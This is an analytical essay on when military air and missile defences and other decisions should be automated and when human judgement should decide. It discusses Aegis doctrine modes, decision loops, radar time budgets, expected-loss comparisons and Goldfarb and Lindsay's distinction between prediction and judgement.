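# Automation and human judgement in time-critical military decisions

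## What does it mean to get the right information to the right people in time?

Armed forces are automating more of the work between noticing a threat and acting on it. Automated air and missile defences have existed since at least the 1980s, and newer software sorts intelligence, identifies objects in images and proposes plans. A military decision can fail because it comes too late, because the person who makes it lacks information, or because the wrong person makes it. Avoiding one of these failures often makes another more likely, because waiting for better information and passing the decision to a more suitable officer both take time. Soldiers and scholars have argued for decades about how much of a decision a machine can take over without making it worse.

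### Command and control

Command and control is the organisation and flow of information by which a military directs its forces. In *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) prefer the US Defense Department dictionary's definition, a designated commander's "exercise of authority and direction" over the forces under him. An order comes at the end of a long process in which people collect and analyse information, take stock of their resources, plan and coordinate.

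Armies are hierarchies mainly because one person can attend to only so much. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that no commander could give orders directly to 10,000 soldiers. Many team sports have between five and a dozen players a side, he added, and a football match with a hundred players a side and fifty balls would need a completely different organisation. Scharre led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 of 2012. He is now executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, according to CNAS's *AI Goes to War* (2026).

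Layers of command solve that problem but add delay. If every leader directs five subordinates, a force of 10,000 needs six layers below its commander. A report from the front then goes through six handovers to reach the commander, and the order goes through six more on the way back. At ten minutes each, the handovers take two hours, even if the commander decides at once.

One old answer is to let the person who already has the information decide. Helmuth von Moltke, the nineteenth-century Prussian general, gave his commanders general directives instead of detailed orders and encouraged them to act on their own judgement, an approach that English-speaking armies call mission command. Simonetti and Tripodi fear that modern networks are undoing it, because faster information can put a decision in the wrong hands. A commander at a distant headquarters who can watch a squad in real time may start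 directing its every move instead of guiding it, and political leaders may bypass the staffs that exist to advise them. Simonetti and Tripodi argue from doctrine and history, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Giving everyone the same picture may therefore be the wrong aim. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, want software to condense field reports on their way up the chain of command and reduce guidance to a few usable lines on its way down. They consider it a strength of mission command that people at different levels know different things. There may also be more than one right person. In Metis' *What degree of human involvement should there be* (2021), an interview with a German military university's research project, Scharre explained that when a ship launches a cruise missile, some people plan the targets, others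 approve the list, a commander authorises the launch, and somebody else may press the button.

### The decision cycle

Military writers describe command as a decision cycle in which a force senses its surroundings, interprets what it senses, decides, acts, and then starts again because its action has changed the surroundings. The best-known version is the observe-orient-decide-act loop, which US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised to describe jet dogfights in the Korean War, according to Breaking Defense. Boyd concluded that a pilot's survival depended less on his aircraft's raw performance than on how easily he could see what was happening and adjust, which sometimes depended on details of cockpit design.

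People later applied the loop to headquarters and even to nations. This stretches the idea considerably, because a pilot goes through all four steps himself in seconds, while a headquarters divides them among many people. In both cases, though, the opponent is also running a cycle, so a slow cycle is ruinous unless the enemy is slow too.

Scharre's example is the US advance on Baghdad in 2003. American bombing had knocked out Iraqi headquarters and radio communications while the ground forces moved quickly. Iraqi commanders could still get reports of US positions that were accurate when sent, but by the time they reacted, the troops had moved on. For example, a column moving at ten kilometres an hour would be sixty kilometres from its reported position by the time commanders gave an order based on a six-hour-old report.

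An automatic response would have helped the Iraqis little. A battery that fired automatically at the last reported position would still have hit an empty road, though slightly sooner, because the delay came from the broken links and probably not from the officers' deliberation. The case is weak evidence for how much command and control matters by itself, since US forces also had control of the air and much better equipment.

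### Two remedies for a late decision

The time budget of a decision is the time between the first usable warning and the last moment a response can still work. Scharre gives twenty minutes as a plausible flight time for attacking missiles, depending on the range. Suppose an air base could receive warning at the moment of launch and needs eight minutes to get its aircraft off the ground. Its time budget is twelve minutes. If the warning takes nine of those minutes to pass through other headquarters, the base commander has three left to understand it and decide.

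One remedy is to get information to the commander faster, cutting the nine minutes to one and leaving him eleven to think. The other is to remove him from the response, so that the warning itself triggers the evacuation. Both make the response faster, and discussions of "decision speed" often blur them, but a better network saves the time information spends in transit, while removing the commander saves the time he would have spent thinking. Saving his thinking time is pure gain if the answer was never in doubt, but a loss if thinking would have changed it.

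People also need some minimum time to understand a warning and choose a response. If the total time available is shorter than that, even an instantaneous network delivers the warning too late for them to use it.

### Speeding up the information

In an artillery strike, for example, a satellite photographs an enemy position, an analyst recognises it, somebody converts the image into coordinates for a gun crew, and an officer approves the strike. The US Army wants to shorten this process, which Scharre says takes hours and might in future take minutes. Taking minutes is a goal and a forecast that nobody has yet shown to be achievable in general. He expects much of the gain to come from what he calls "business process automation", meaning software that replaces spreadsheets and messages passed along by hand. Using this software does not require taking the decision away from the officer.

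Decision-support systems do more than carry messages. They sort, rank or recommend but leave the decision to a person. The Pentagon's Maven, for example, flags possible targets in imagery for people to review. According to *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), such systems now detect patterns, generate explanations and recommend courses of action. According to *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), commanders are most interested in them at the operational level of war, between the single battle and overall strategy, because commanders there must combine a great deal of information quickly before making life-and-death choices.

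Joint all-domain command and control (JADC2) is the Pentagon's ambition to connect the sensors of every US service, on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, to whichever commander and weapon can best use what they detect. In *More than Half the Battle*, a CNAS report on information and command, Dougherty (2021) acknowledged that the Pentagon had belatedly begun to make progress, but objected that its solutions were technical while many of the difficulties that China and Russia create are psychological and organisational. He also objected that too many officials hoped the right architecture would restore the dominance US forces had enjoyed since the Gulf War.

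It is hard to judge from public sources how much of the joint network works in 2026. The Army has its own effort, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College's press, classes it among AI-enabled mission-command systems. Pfaff, writing in August 2026, sees the central difficulty as knowing when commanders should trust conclusions that machines have helped to produce, and no longer as simply technological. Programme names are little guide to speed. A better measure would be the time from image to usable coordinates, which Scharre still put in hours.

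Dougherty's doubts came largely from wargames. Over eighteen months, he and his colleagues ran more than ten of them, set around 2030, between US teams and teams playing China or Russia. The opposing side gained the advantage in nearly every scenario where the US players used current concepts, usually by following a fairly consistent script of attacks on US information and command systems. US teams that lost their picture of the battle often could not recover. When networks stayed intact, the result was also disastrous, because both sides could hit each other accurately at long range. In the Pacific games, typical losses of ships and aircraft exceeded the combined US and Japanese losses at Coral Sea and Midway, two of the costliest air and naval battles of the Second World War.

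Wargames record what players do under the designers' assumptions, and they cannot measure how well a real network would hold up. The central finding is still believable, because the United States itself attacked the links first in Iraq. Dougherty concluded that US forces should train to fight with poor information, delegate more when communications fail, and build networks that translate between systems instead of forcing all of them onto one standard. He also recommended limited autonomy for machines, to relieve overloaded staffs and speed up their decisions. Besides speed, another argument for automation is that a machine at the scene can respond when no message gets through, although a lieutenant with clear instructions can do so too.

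### Removing the person

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Scharre defines it by the decision cycle, in which a weapon that people have built and launched senses, identifies, decides and attacks on its own. He told Metis that he saw little use in sorting machines by how intelligent they seem, since people tend to stop calling a machine "autonomous" once they have seen how it works. One existing example is the Israeli Harpy, which loiters over an area and attacks radars it finds there. In 2021 Scharre counted at least thirty countries that had supervised systems of this kind for defence.

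The human role is usually described in terms of a loop. A person is in the loop when they must approve each action, as a drone crew does before each missile launch. They are on the loop when they can only stop the action, like a sailor supervising a ship's missile defence in automatic mode. They are out of the loop when they can do neither in time, as when a Harpy has found a radar to attack. A supervisor who has a stop button but only one second to use it is therefore effectively out of the loop. Senior US officers commonly say that people should stay in the loop, but Scharre notes that this is not official US policy.

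Simonetti and Tripodi would let machines speed up observing, orienting and acting while a human on the loop keeps control of the decision. This division assumes that every decision calls for judgement, but some don't, because they respond to a fixed stimulus, a warning whose meaning and correct response a military can decide in advance. In open war, an object diving at a warship at missile speed is close to a fixed stimulus, and the correct response is to shoot it down. Troops gathering near a border are not a fixed stimulus, since they may be there for an exercise, a bluff or an invasion.

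Judgement means deciding what matters and how to interpret a situation when no rule set in advance settles it. Prediction is the narrower task of using data to fill in missing information, such as what an object is. Scharre illustrates the difference with a drone watching someone in a dark alley. Identifying whether the person is holding a rifle or a rake is prediction, and with enough images under different lighting a machine could probably become better at it than people. Deciding whether a person with a rifle is an enemy fighter takes judgement, because it depends on what the person was doing beforehand and on local habits, such as whether civilians carry rifles for protection against bandits.

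### The claim to be tested

Together, these distinctions imply that militaries should automate the response when the stimulus is fixed, and otherwise keep people in the decision and give them better information. Scharre makes a similar distinction. He favours AI where a military has, or can create, good data on what performance looks like and a clear measure of better performance, and he is cautious where the right answer depends on context and judgement. The two tests can give different results. A tripwire responds to a fixed stimulus without using any data, while a classifier trained on millions of photographs may score well on a clear measure even though nobody has decided what should be done in response to its findings.

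Brookings' *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) also says that machines may replace people where problems are well defined and relevant data is plentiful, but that such situations are rare in war. Military problems tend to be ambiguous and reliable data sparse, so on this view AI increases the need for people who can choose which data to collect, which predictions to make and which decisions to take. If that is right, the rule may be correct but justify very little automation in war.

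The need for speed favours automation. Scharre (2017), in *Highlighting Artificial Intelligence*, observed that machines can win on speed and cost even when their decisions are worse. In stock trading, for example, a person's better judgement doesn't help because the trade is over before he can make it. People remain better at dealing with novelty, he thought, but the range of situations in which they cannot react fast enough was already growing beyond missile defence. The range of fixed stimuli may not grow with it. Neither automation nor human judgement solves the problem of a warning that is both ambiguous and too fast for a person, and a military that expects many such warnings has to find more time or choose which kind of error it would rather risk.

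## When should the response to a warning be automatic?

The case for an automatic response is strongest when a person's approval would come too late. Missile defence at sea is the usual example, for simple geometric reasons.

### A ship's time budget

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a missile that skims the waves until it is fairly close. The radar horizon, the distance at which a ship's radar can first detect the missile, depends on how high the radar stands and how high the missile flies. With both heights in metres, the distance in kilometres is roughly

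4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

The factor of 4.12 accounts for the size of the Earth and the slight downward bending of radar waves in the atmosphere. For a radar 20 metres above the sea and a missile flying at 5 metres, the horizon is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 92 seconds. At 850 metres per second, two and a half times the speed of sound, it takes about 32 seconds. These heights and speeds are illustrative and do not describe any particular ship or weapon.

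The crew cannot spend all of those seconds deciding. The radar must track the object long enough to establish its course, and an interceptor must fly out to meet it. Suppose tracking takes 8 seconds, the interceptor averages 900 metres per second, and the ship has to destroy the missile at least 3 kilometres away so that the debris falls short. That leaves about 71 seconds to decide against the slower missile and 18 against the faster one. A prudent captain also wants time for a second shot. If the crew needs 5 seconds to see that the first interceptor has missed, it must launch that interceptor earlier, which leaves even less time to decide.

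| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From radar horizon to ship | 92 s | 32 s |
| Left for deciding, one shot | 71 s | 18 s |
| Left for deciding, with time for a second shot | 60 s | 1.5 s |

*Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) describes a demonstration at the US Navy's training school for the Aegis ship defence system in Dahlgren, Virginia. Working by hand, the sailors identified a simulated threat, prepared the shot and launched in well under a minute. That would be fast enough against the slower missile but probably not against the faster one, and the sailors had the advantage of knowing that a target was coming.

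Manual control gets harder as the number of missiles grows. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the school, told Scharre that it works against one or two threats. In a real fight, the same ten or twelve people on watch might also be directing fighters, shooting at patrol boats and launching a helicopter while cruise missiles came in from several directions. Aegis can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), which is too many for a dozen people to consider individually.

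According to CNAS (2021), the US military began adding autonomous functions to air defence after the Japanese suicide attacks off Okinawa in 1945, and the threat of atomic bombers hastened the work. From the late 1950s, the SAGE system combined reports from radars around the edge of the continental United States, turned them into tracks and identified which defences could reach each target. Its operators still gave the order to engage, but they no longer had to spend time assembling the radar picture. That saved enough time against bombers that were hours away, but it would not be enough against a missile 28 kilometres away.

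Automation has advantages besides speed. A machine does not tire or lose track of one target while dealing with another, and it can apply a rule for holding fire as consistently as a rule for shooting. Scharre thinks that well-written Aegis rules would not have fired on the Iranian airliner that the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. Michael Horowitz is a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09. He told Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that a system that hits a specific target more effectively than an 18-year-old on his fifth cigarette seems the better weapon, so long as a person remains responsible for its use. Automation also lets the most experienced people spend weeks deciding how to respond to a missile, instead of leaving the decision to whoever is on watch when it appears.

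### Aegis and rules written in advance

Aegis, for example, links a warship's radar to its weapons and has been in service since 1983. Watermolen (2025), in the US Navy article *The shield of the fleet*, credits it with cutting the time from detection to engagement to seconds.

Preparation starts months before a deployment. According to *Army of None*, a board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors drafts rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements, based on what it knows about the mission and the region. The captain approves them. A rule might cover any object that approaches from the direction of a hostile coast at more than 250 metres per second, below an altitude of 50 metres, and without a friendly identification signal. A destroyer in the Persian Gulf may carry different rules from one in the western Pacific because Iranian and Chinese missiles differ.

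The captain also chooses how much the computer does when an object fits a rule. In manual operation, sailors carry out the engagement themselves. In Semi-Auto, the computer works out part of the firing solution (the data needed to hit the target), and a person decides whether to fire. Auto SM automates more, but a person must still act before anything launches. In Auto-Special, the ship fires at whatever meets the rule unless somebody intervenes. A captain can use different settings for different threats, such as Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which give less warning.

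When the ship reaches its patrol area, the crew tests the rules against the real traffic there to see whether anything harmless would trigger them. The test is safe because no voltage can reach the weapons until an officer turns a hardware key. In the Dahlgren demonstration, Semi-Auto cut the time to fire by more than half, and in Auto-Special the missiles launched within seconds. Even so, the officer in charge kept a hand on the same key throughout and switched the weapons off again as soon as the missile had launched. In a final run, the crew destroyed their own simulated missile in flight.

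There are several ways to stop Aegis. A supervisor with a second and a half to act could hardly prevent a wrong first shot, but he could still shut the system down before it fired more. Scharre and Horowitz (2015) make this point about supervised defences generally in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*.

The automatic rules are off most of the time. Galluch said he was comfortable sailing in the Gulf for months with none active, as long as tested rules were ready, since a crew can activate them in seconds. Only the captain has the authority to activate them, though he can delegate that authority in writing to the officer on watch.

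Galluch said the aim was always "a conscious decision to fire a weapon", even in Auto-Special. This stretches the phrase somewhat, because the captain has made a conscious decision about a class of objects and has never considered the particular one that his ship destroys. Deciding by class does no harm if everything that fits the rule deserves the same response. Whether it does depends a good deal on how well the rule describes the threat and how recently somebody checked that the description still holds.

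It also matters who wrote the rules. The operators of the Army's Patriot air defence system who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 could choose from a handful of modes, but designers had fixed the rules years earlier. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that brittleness and vulnerability to deception are design problems, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system enters service. That fits the Patriot of 2003 well but Aegis less well, because each Aegis crew rewrites the rules for its own deployment. Even so, a crew can only write rules about things its sensors measure.

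### Guns, armoured vehicles and the combat record

Closer to the target, there is almost no choice but to automate the response. Phalanx, a radar-guided rapid-fire gun that entered service in 1980, protects ships from missiles that have got past their other defences. Horowitz explained to Schneider that an operator who sees too many missiles coming can switch it to automatic, after which it finds and shoots at them by itself. If such a gun can hit a missile only in the last two kilometres (an illustrative figure), a missile travelling at 300 metres per second is within range for less than seven seconds, and one travelling at 850 metres per second for little more than two.

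Active protection systems for armoured vehicles have even less time. Their sensors detect an incoming rocket or missile, and the system destroys or deflects it just before it hits. The Soviet Union introduced one, Drozd, in 1983, and Israel's Trophy followed in 2007. A rocket fired from 100 metres away at 250 metres per second arrives in 0.4 seconds, about the time a person needs to notice a light and press a button. Scharre said in Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons* that there is no time for a human in the loop. No one can usefully supervise a single interception either, so the crew exercises its control when it switches the system on.

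A mistake by one of these systems also does less damage than a mistake by Aegis. A long-range interceptor can destroy an airliner many kilometres from the ship, while a vehicle's protection system mainly endangers people near the vehicle. Systems with the least time to respond tend to have the shortest reach, which makes automation easier to accept where there is no alternative to it. A very long-range weapon that had to respond within a second or two would be much harder to justify.

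Militaries adopted these defences widely and with little controversy. Scharre had reached the same count of thirty countries by 2015, in work with Horowitz that included countries still developing such systems. They also found Phalanx in 25 navies. Horowitz has since said in an interview that about 40 militaries have fielded autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. Some of the difference may reflect real growth, but his figure is a round one and may include other kinds of weapon. Israel's Iron Dome, which defends against rockets, also has a fully autonomous defensive mode, according to *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*.

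Scharre and Horowitz noted that the systems had been used only in narrow ways. The systems protected bases, ships and vehicles with people in them, and they fired at missiles, rockets and aircraft, not at people. Their operators were close enough to disconnect them by hand if the software failed or an enemy hacked it.

There is less combat evidence than the number of owners suggests. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that militaries had not widely used the automatic modes in conflicts, though he gave no count. Forty years of service therefore show mainly that crews can work with these systems and rarely have accidents, which matters when a ship carries live missiles through crowded waters. They show less about how the automatic modes perform against a capable enemy who has studied the systems' rules and is trying to get round them.

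### What makes a warning a fixed stimulus

The defences that work share a few features, and a warning that lacks any one of them is poorly suited to an automatic response.

A response should be automatic only if a sensor can distinguish the threat from everything harmless in the area. Speed and height are good ways to identify a sea-skimming missile, since nothing harmless flies at 850 metres per second just above the waves, but they are poor ways to tell a bomber from an airliner, because both can fly at the same height and speed. Small drones are also hard to distinguish. Watermolen describes cheap drones as unpredictable and difficult to target, and reports that the Navy now uses machine learning to pick out possible threats from radar clutter.

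There must also be only one right response. A useful test is whether anything the crew could learn in the remaining time would change what they do. Almost nothing would when a missile is seconds from the ship. But when an unidentified aircraft is five minutes away, the crew can call it on the radio, compare its course with airline routes, or turn the ship and see whether it follows, and what they learn might change their response.

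The damage an automatic response can do by mistake must be limited. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, measures the danger of an autonomous system by how much damage it could do before a person can correct it. This depends on what the system does, where it operates and how long the correction takes. At worst, he warns, a faulty weapon could go on attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and every other weapon of the same type might have the same fault, whereas a sleepy sailor's mistake happens on only one ship. Militaries can limit the damage by restricting the weapon's range, its magazine size, the area in which it may fire or how many minutes it stays on.

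A response should be automatic only if it has been tested in conditions close to real ones. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires rigorous checks of hardware and software and realistic testing (Scharre, 2023). Aegis is tested in computer simulations, at sites on land and in live trials at sea, and the engineers tell crews about the defects they could not remove. Even so, tests miss things. In 2007, eight F-22 fighters lost their navigation and some of their communications when they crossed the International Date Line, and they had to follow their tanker aircraft home. Nobody had tested how the software would handle the crossing, although it was predictable, and an enemy's behaviour is far harder to predict.

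Finally, the enemy must be unable to imitate the signature cheaply. To imitate a supersonic missile convincingly, an enemy needs something that flies nearly as fast, which is expensive. A radar transmission is far easier to fake. A weapon that attacks any radar of a certain type can be lured to a cheap transmitter, or to a real radar that the enemy has put on the roof of a school or hospital, a danger that Horowitz raised about the radar-seeking missiles of the 1980s. The enemy can also use decoys to exploit a defence's speed. If every decoy draws an interceptor that costs fifty times as much, a defence that follows its rules perfectly can still empty the ship's magazine before the real attack arrives.

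These features depend on the situation as much as on the weapon. All of them may hold for a low, fast object near a warship in mid-ocean during a war. Several may no longer hold within an hour if the ship sails into a strait full of airliners, fishing boats and patrols from a country it is not at war with.

### Weighing a late shot against a false one

A simple rule, which is not military doctrine, can illustrate the trade-off. It extends Scharre's description of risk as the probability of a failure together with its consequences.

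Suppose a warning arrives, and the choice is between a system that always fires at once and one that waits for a person's approval. Let p be the chance that the threat is real, and L the loss if the attack succeeds. Let d be the chance that waiting for approval makes the response too late. Let F be the loss from firing at something harmless, and r the share of those firings that the person prevents. For simplicity, assume that a shot fired in time always works.

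The automatic system then loses something only when the alarm is false, so its expected loss is (1−p)·F. With the human check, the expected loss has two parts. The response to a real attack may come too late, which costs p·d·L on average, and the person may approve a false firing anyway, which costs (1−p)·(1−r)·F. Automation has the smaller expected loss when

p·d·L > (1−p)·r·F

The left side is what the delay costs, and the right side is what the check saves.

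Suppose a missile is so fast that the crew will usually be too late, so d is 0.8. The ship has 300 people aboard, a harmless aircraft would have 150, and the check catches half of all false firings, so r is 0.5. If the threat is 90 per cent likely to be real, the delay causes 0.9 × 0.8 × 300 = 216 deaths on average and the check prevents 0.1 × 0.5 × 150 = 7.5, so the response should be automatic. If the threat is only 1 per cent likely to be real, the delay causes 2.4 deaths and the check prevents about 74, so a person should still do the check. The deaths caused and prevented are equal when p is about 24 per cent.

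The time available affects d. Against the slower missile, a practised crew might be late only one time in fifty, which makes d 0.02. Even when the threat is 90 per cent likely to be real, the delay then loses 5.4 lives, fewer than the 7.5 that the check saves. Better radar coverage or faster communications can thus remove the reason for automating, and faster enemy missiles can restore it. The value of r also depends on time. A person who has a second and a half to decide will approve nearly everything, and a check that prevents no false firings only adds delay.

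The inequality compares only two options, and a captain has at least one more, which is to leave the weapons off. The expected loss is then p·L, where L is the whole loss from an attack that nobody tries to stop.

| Expected loss of life | Threat 90% likely | Threat 1% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Fire automatically | 15 | 148.5 |
| Fire only with a person's approval | 223.5 | about 77 |
| Do not fire | 270 | 3 |

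When the threat is very unlikely, holding fire is much better than either letting the machine respond or having a person check the warning in a hurry. With these numbers, giving a person the option of firing would make sense only if they caught more than 99 per cent of false alarms. This is roughly how Galluch described a normal patrol, with the rules tested and ready but none active.

The rule leaves out several important factors. People sometimes hold fire when they should shoot, even with time to spare. If they do so in one case in ten, the chance that a real attack by the fast missile gets through the check rises only from 0.8 to 0.82, which hardly matters. For the slow missile, it rises from 0.02 to about 0.12, which is enough to reverse the answer at 90 per cent. Interceptors can also miss, and a machine may fail to respond to a real attack that does not fit its rules. A faulty system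 may also fire many times, so that F covers several aircraft instead of one.

Other omissions are harder to fix by adding another variable. Counting lives gives equal weight to the ship's crew and the passengers of an airliner, a moral position some governments would not share. It also ignores the chance that shooting down another country's aircraft starts a war. An enemy who learns that a ship fires automatically above a certain threshold has a reason to trigger false warnings above it, so p may fall once the automatic mode is on.

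The value of p is the hardest number to supply, because it depends on how many approaching objects are hostile as well as on the radar. Suppose an attacking missile or aircraft is nine times as likely as a harmless object to produce a particular track. In a war zone where half of all approaching objects are hostile, that track means a 90 per cent chance of an attack. In a busy strait in peacetime, with one hostile object for every 891 harmless ones, the chance is 1 per cent. The ship should fire at once in the war zone, but its crew should almost certainly hold fire in the strait.

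A captain has to work out which of these situations he is in from intelligence reports, relations with the country offshore, recent events and how much he believes of what he has heard, because the radar screen can't show him. A military can write down in advance what the ship should do once Auto-Special is on, but deciding to turn it on, and noticing when to turn it off, takes judgement.

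## Which decisions cannot be reduced to a rule set in advance?

A captain has no rule that settles whether to switch on his ship's automatic defences. Scharre's test, which is whether there is good data and a clear measure of success, helps to identify other decisions of this kind. Self-driving cars pass the test, he told 80,000 Hours, because developers can record a great deal of driving, add simulated journeys, try the cars on real roads and count the accidents.

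### A figure in a dark alley

Scharre's example of a drone watching a figure in a dark alley shows how quickly a task can stop passing this test. Telling a rifle from a rake passes, because an army can count a classifier's mistakes on photographs kept out of its training. But even if the classifier never made a mistake, the chance that an armed man is an enemy would still depend on who else carries rifles. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in twenty men out at night is a fighter and that nine in ten fighters are armed. An armed man would then be a fighter about 70 per cent of the time in a district where 2 per cent of civilians carry rifles, but about 9 per cent of the time in a district where half of civilians carry them against bandits.

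Scharre also imagines a man with a shovel whom soldiers have just seen burying a bomb. He is an enemy fighter, but a classifier would correctly classify the shovel as a harmless tool. The act that identifies him as a fighter happened some minutes earlier, perhaps in view of a different sensor.

A system that had followed the man all evening, or that knew the local habits, would be better at judging who he was. Much of the difficulty is therefore missing information, and filling it in is prediction. But an army can rarely check such predictions. It knows which of its photographs show rifles, but it may never learn for certain who the man was, so it can't easily tell how well a system identifies fighters.

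International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, bars direct attacks on civilians "unless and for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities, as *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets out. The man is clearly taking part while he buries the bomb, but it is harder to say whether he still is an hour later, when he is walking home with the shovel. More information would not settle that question, so somebody has to choose an answer before software can apply it.

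*Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) objects that critics define autonomous weapons too broadly and hold them to a standard that the law does not set. The objection is fair against anyone who demands certainty from a machine, since soldiers in the same situation would not be certain either. But it mainly concerns whether such a weapon would be legal, and an army could still sensibly refuse to use a legal weapon it could not check.

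### The girl with the goats

Scharre faced a harder case himself in 2004. According to Burt (2018), his team of Army Rangers was taking cover in the mountains of Afghanistan when a girl of five or six came towards them with a couple of goats. She walked in long loops around the soldiers, glancing at them, and they realised that she was reporting their position to the Taliban by radio. Scharre told an audience at Stanford that the rules of war would have let his team shoot her, but that doing so was not an option (Stanford News, 2019). The team moved somewhere safer to regroup.

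On Scharre's reading, the law permitted the soldiers to shoot the girl but did not require it, so a robot that held its fire would also have complied. His claim to Freethink that a robot programmed to comply perfectly with the laws of war "would have killed this little girl" therefore doesn't quite follow. The robot would have killed her only if its designers had programmed it to shoot whenever the law allowed.

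Programmers could also have written a rule against shooting young children, but they would have had to think of the case beforehand, choose an age and find a way for a sensor to estimate it. An enemy who learned of the rule would have a reason to send more children. The Rangers left, an option that a choice between firing and holding fire omits. Programmers could add that option too, but they would have to keep adding options for as long as the war produced situations they had not imagined.

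When commanders cannot set a rule in advance, they often give deliberately vague orders. Scharre gives the example of an order that allows soldiers to use force in self-defence but tells them not to start a war. He says people can work with such an order even if they are unsure what it means in practice, because it implies that their superiors trust them to work it out.

That order is vague so that the officer can judge each case. Suppose a foreign warship points its targeting radar at a patrol vessel, which may be the last step before an attack or may be ordinary harassment. A rule to fire whenever a targeting radar locks on protects the crew but could start a war over a routine provocation, while a rule to fire only after the other side has fired avoids that risk but may get the crew killed. Under the order, the officer has to balance the two dangers using what he knows about the warship,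 current diplomacy and his own government. A headquarters could decide the balance in advance for radar locks, but it would have to do so again for ramming, warning shots, drones overhead and any other tactic the other side tried.

Scharre doubts that AI systems would understand the consequences of such actions in the way people do, though he allows that they might.

### Cheaper prediction, more valuable judgement

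The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue in an essay for Brookings, and again in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), that AI should increase the need for people in war. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, which correspond roughly to the four steps of Boyd's loop. They say that nearly all of machine learning's achievements are in prediction.

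Goldfarb and Lindsay think that prediction and judgement are complements. In economics, two goods are complements if a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other, as when cheaper bread leads people to buy more butter. A prediction is useless until somebody has decided what the possible outcomes are worth, so an army that can make a thousand predictions a day needs many more such decisions than one that can make ten.

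The alley shows why. Let q be the chance that the armed man is a fighter, B the benefit of stopping a fighter, and C the cost of killing a civilian. Leaving everything else aside, shooting is worth it only if

q > C / (B + C)

Someone who considers killing a civilian nine times as bad as letting a fighter escape should shoot only if q is above 90 per cent, while someone who considers the two equally bad should shoot if q is above 50 per cent. In the district where few civilians are armed, q was about 70 per cent, so the first person would hold fire and the second would shoot on the same prediction. Better data could make q more accurate, but it could not show which of them was right about C.

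Goldfarb and Lindsay say that people can exercise judgement in advance if they can define precisely what a machine should do and when. One judgement can then govern many cases. This encourages an organisation to concentrate decisions at the top, where a commander sets the terms for machines everywhere. Where cases vary too much for that, whoever is nearest must make a new judgement for each prediction, and decisions spread downwards. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare this with medicine, where some diagnoses lead straight to a standard treatment, while patients with diabetes or depression need treatments that depend on their circumstances.

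They sort military tasks by how much data there is and how difficult the judgement is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear aims** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon picks the wrong target |
| **Difficult or contested aims** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

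People are probably most tempted to automate wrongly when aims are clear but data is sparse, because a precise goal makes a weapon look ready for automation. The weapon will pursue that goal efficiently using poor information, and fire at civilians or friendly troops. When data is plentiful but aims are difficult, the software may be very useful, but people have to keep checking whether the data still describes the situation and whether the mission has changed.

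The same equipment can belong in different parts of the table depending on the situation. A ship's missile defence has clear aims and fairly good data in open war, but in a tense strait in peacetime it moves towards the opposite corner, because there are few examples of attacks there and the government wants both to protect the ship and to avoid war.

Goldfarb and Lindsay support the theory with a broad history. Machines first took over much of the moving and shooting, and later much of the collecting and distributing of information, and each time the remaining human work became more demanding. Forces with precise weapons, for instance, needed larger headquarters to decide where to aim them. This pattern suggests that a third wave of automation would have the same effect, but can't prove it. The theory also predicts that an enemy will attack whatever is scarce. If a force relies on its people's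 judgement, its opponents have more reason to use disinformation, to divide its allies and to change the problem its machines have learned to solve.

### Writing the values down

If some judgements can be made in advance and applied to many cases, a military could try to write all of them down. DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021) propose something close to this in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*. They divide a choice into listing the alternatives, listing the possible results, estimating how likely each result is, and deciding how much each is worth. They argue that machines should do most of the listing and estimating, because people are bad at probability and few can correctly combine even two conditional probabilities. Commanders should set the values, which they can do beforehand, so that a system can act at machine speed and still follow their priorities.

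In their example, a commander gives 1,000 points to the destruction of an enemy aircraft carrier and minus 500 to the loss of a fighter jet. She should be indifferent between sinking one carrier without loss and sinking two carriers but losing two jets, since both score 1,000 points. If she prefers one, the points are wrong and she should change them.

Scoring outcomes in points is more honest than leaving the trade-off unspoken, and it makes somebody responsible for that trade-off. But points that work in one situation can mislead in another. On the same scale, sinking ten carriers and losing eighteen jets is worth 1,000 points, the same as sinking one carrier, though nearly every commander would consider it better. A commander might also refuse to lose two jets for a second carrier if they were her last two, or if peace talks were due to begin the next morning. She can add terms for the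 number of jets left and the state of the talks, but only if she knows beforehand that they will matter. The method therefore still requires judgement, but at an earlier time, and it works best for the repeated, familiar choices that a fixed stimulus already allows.

### What war does to stable conditions

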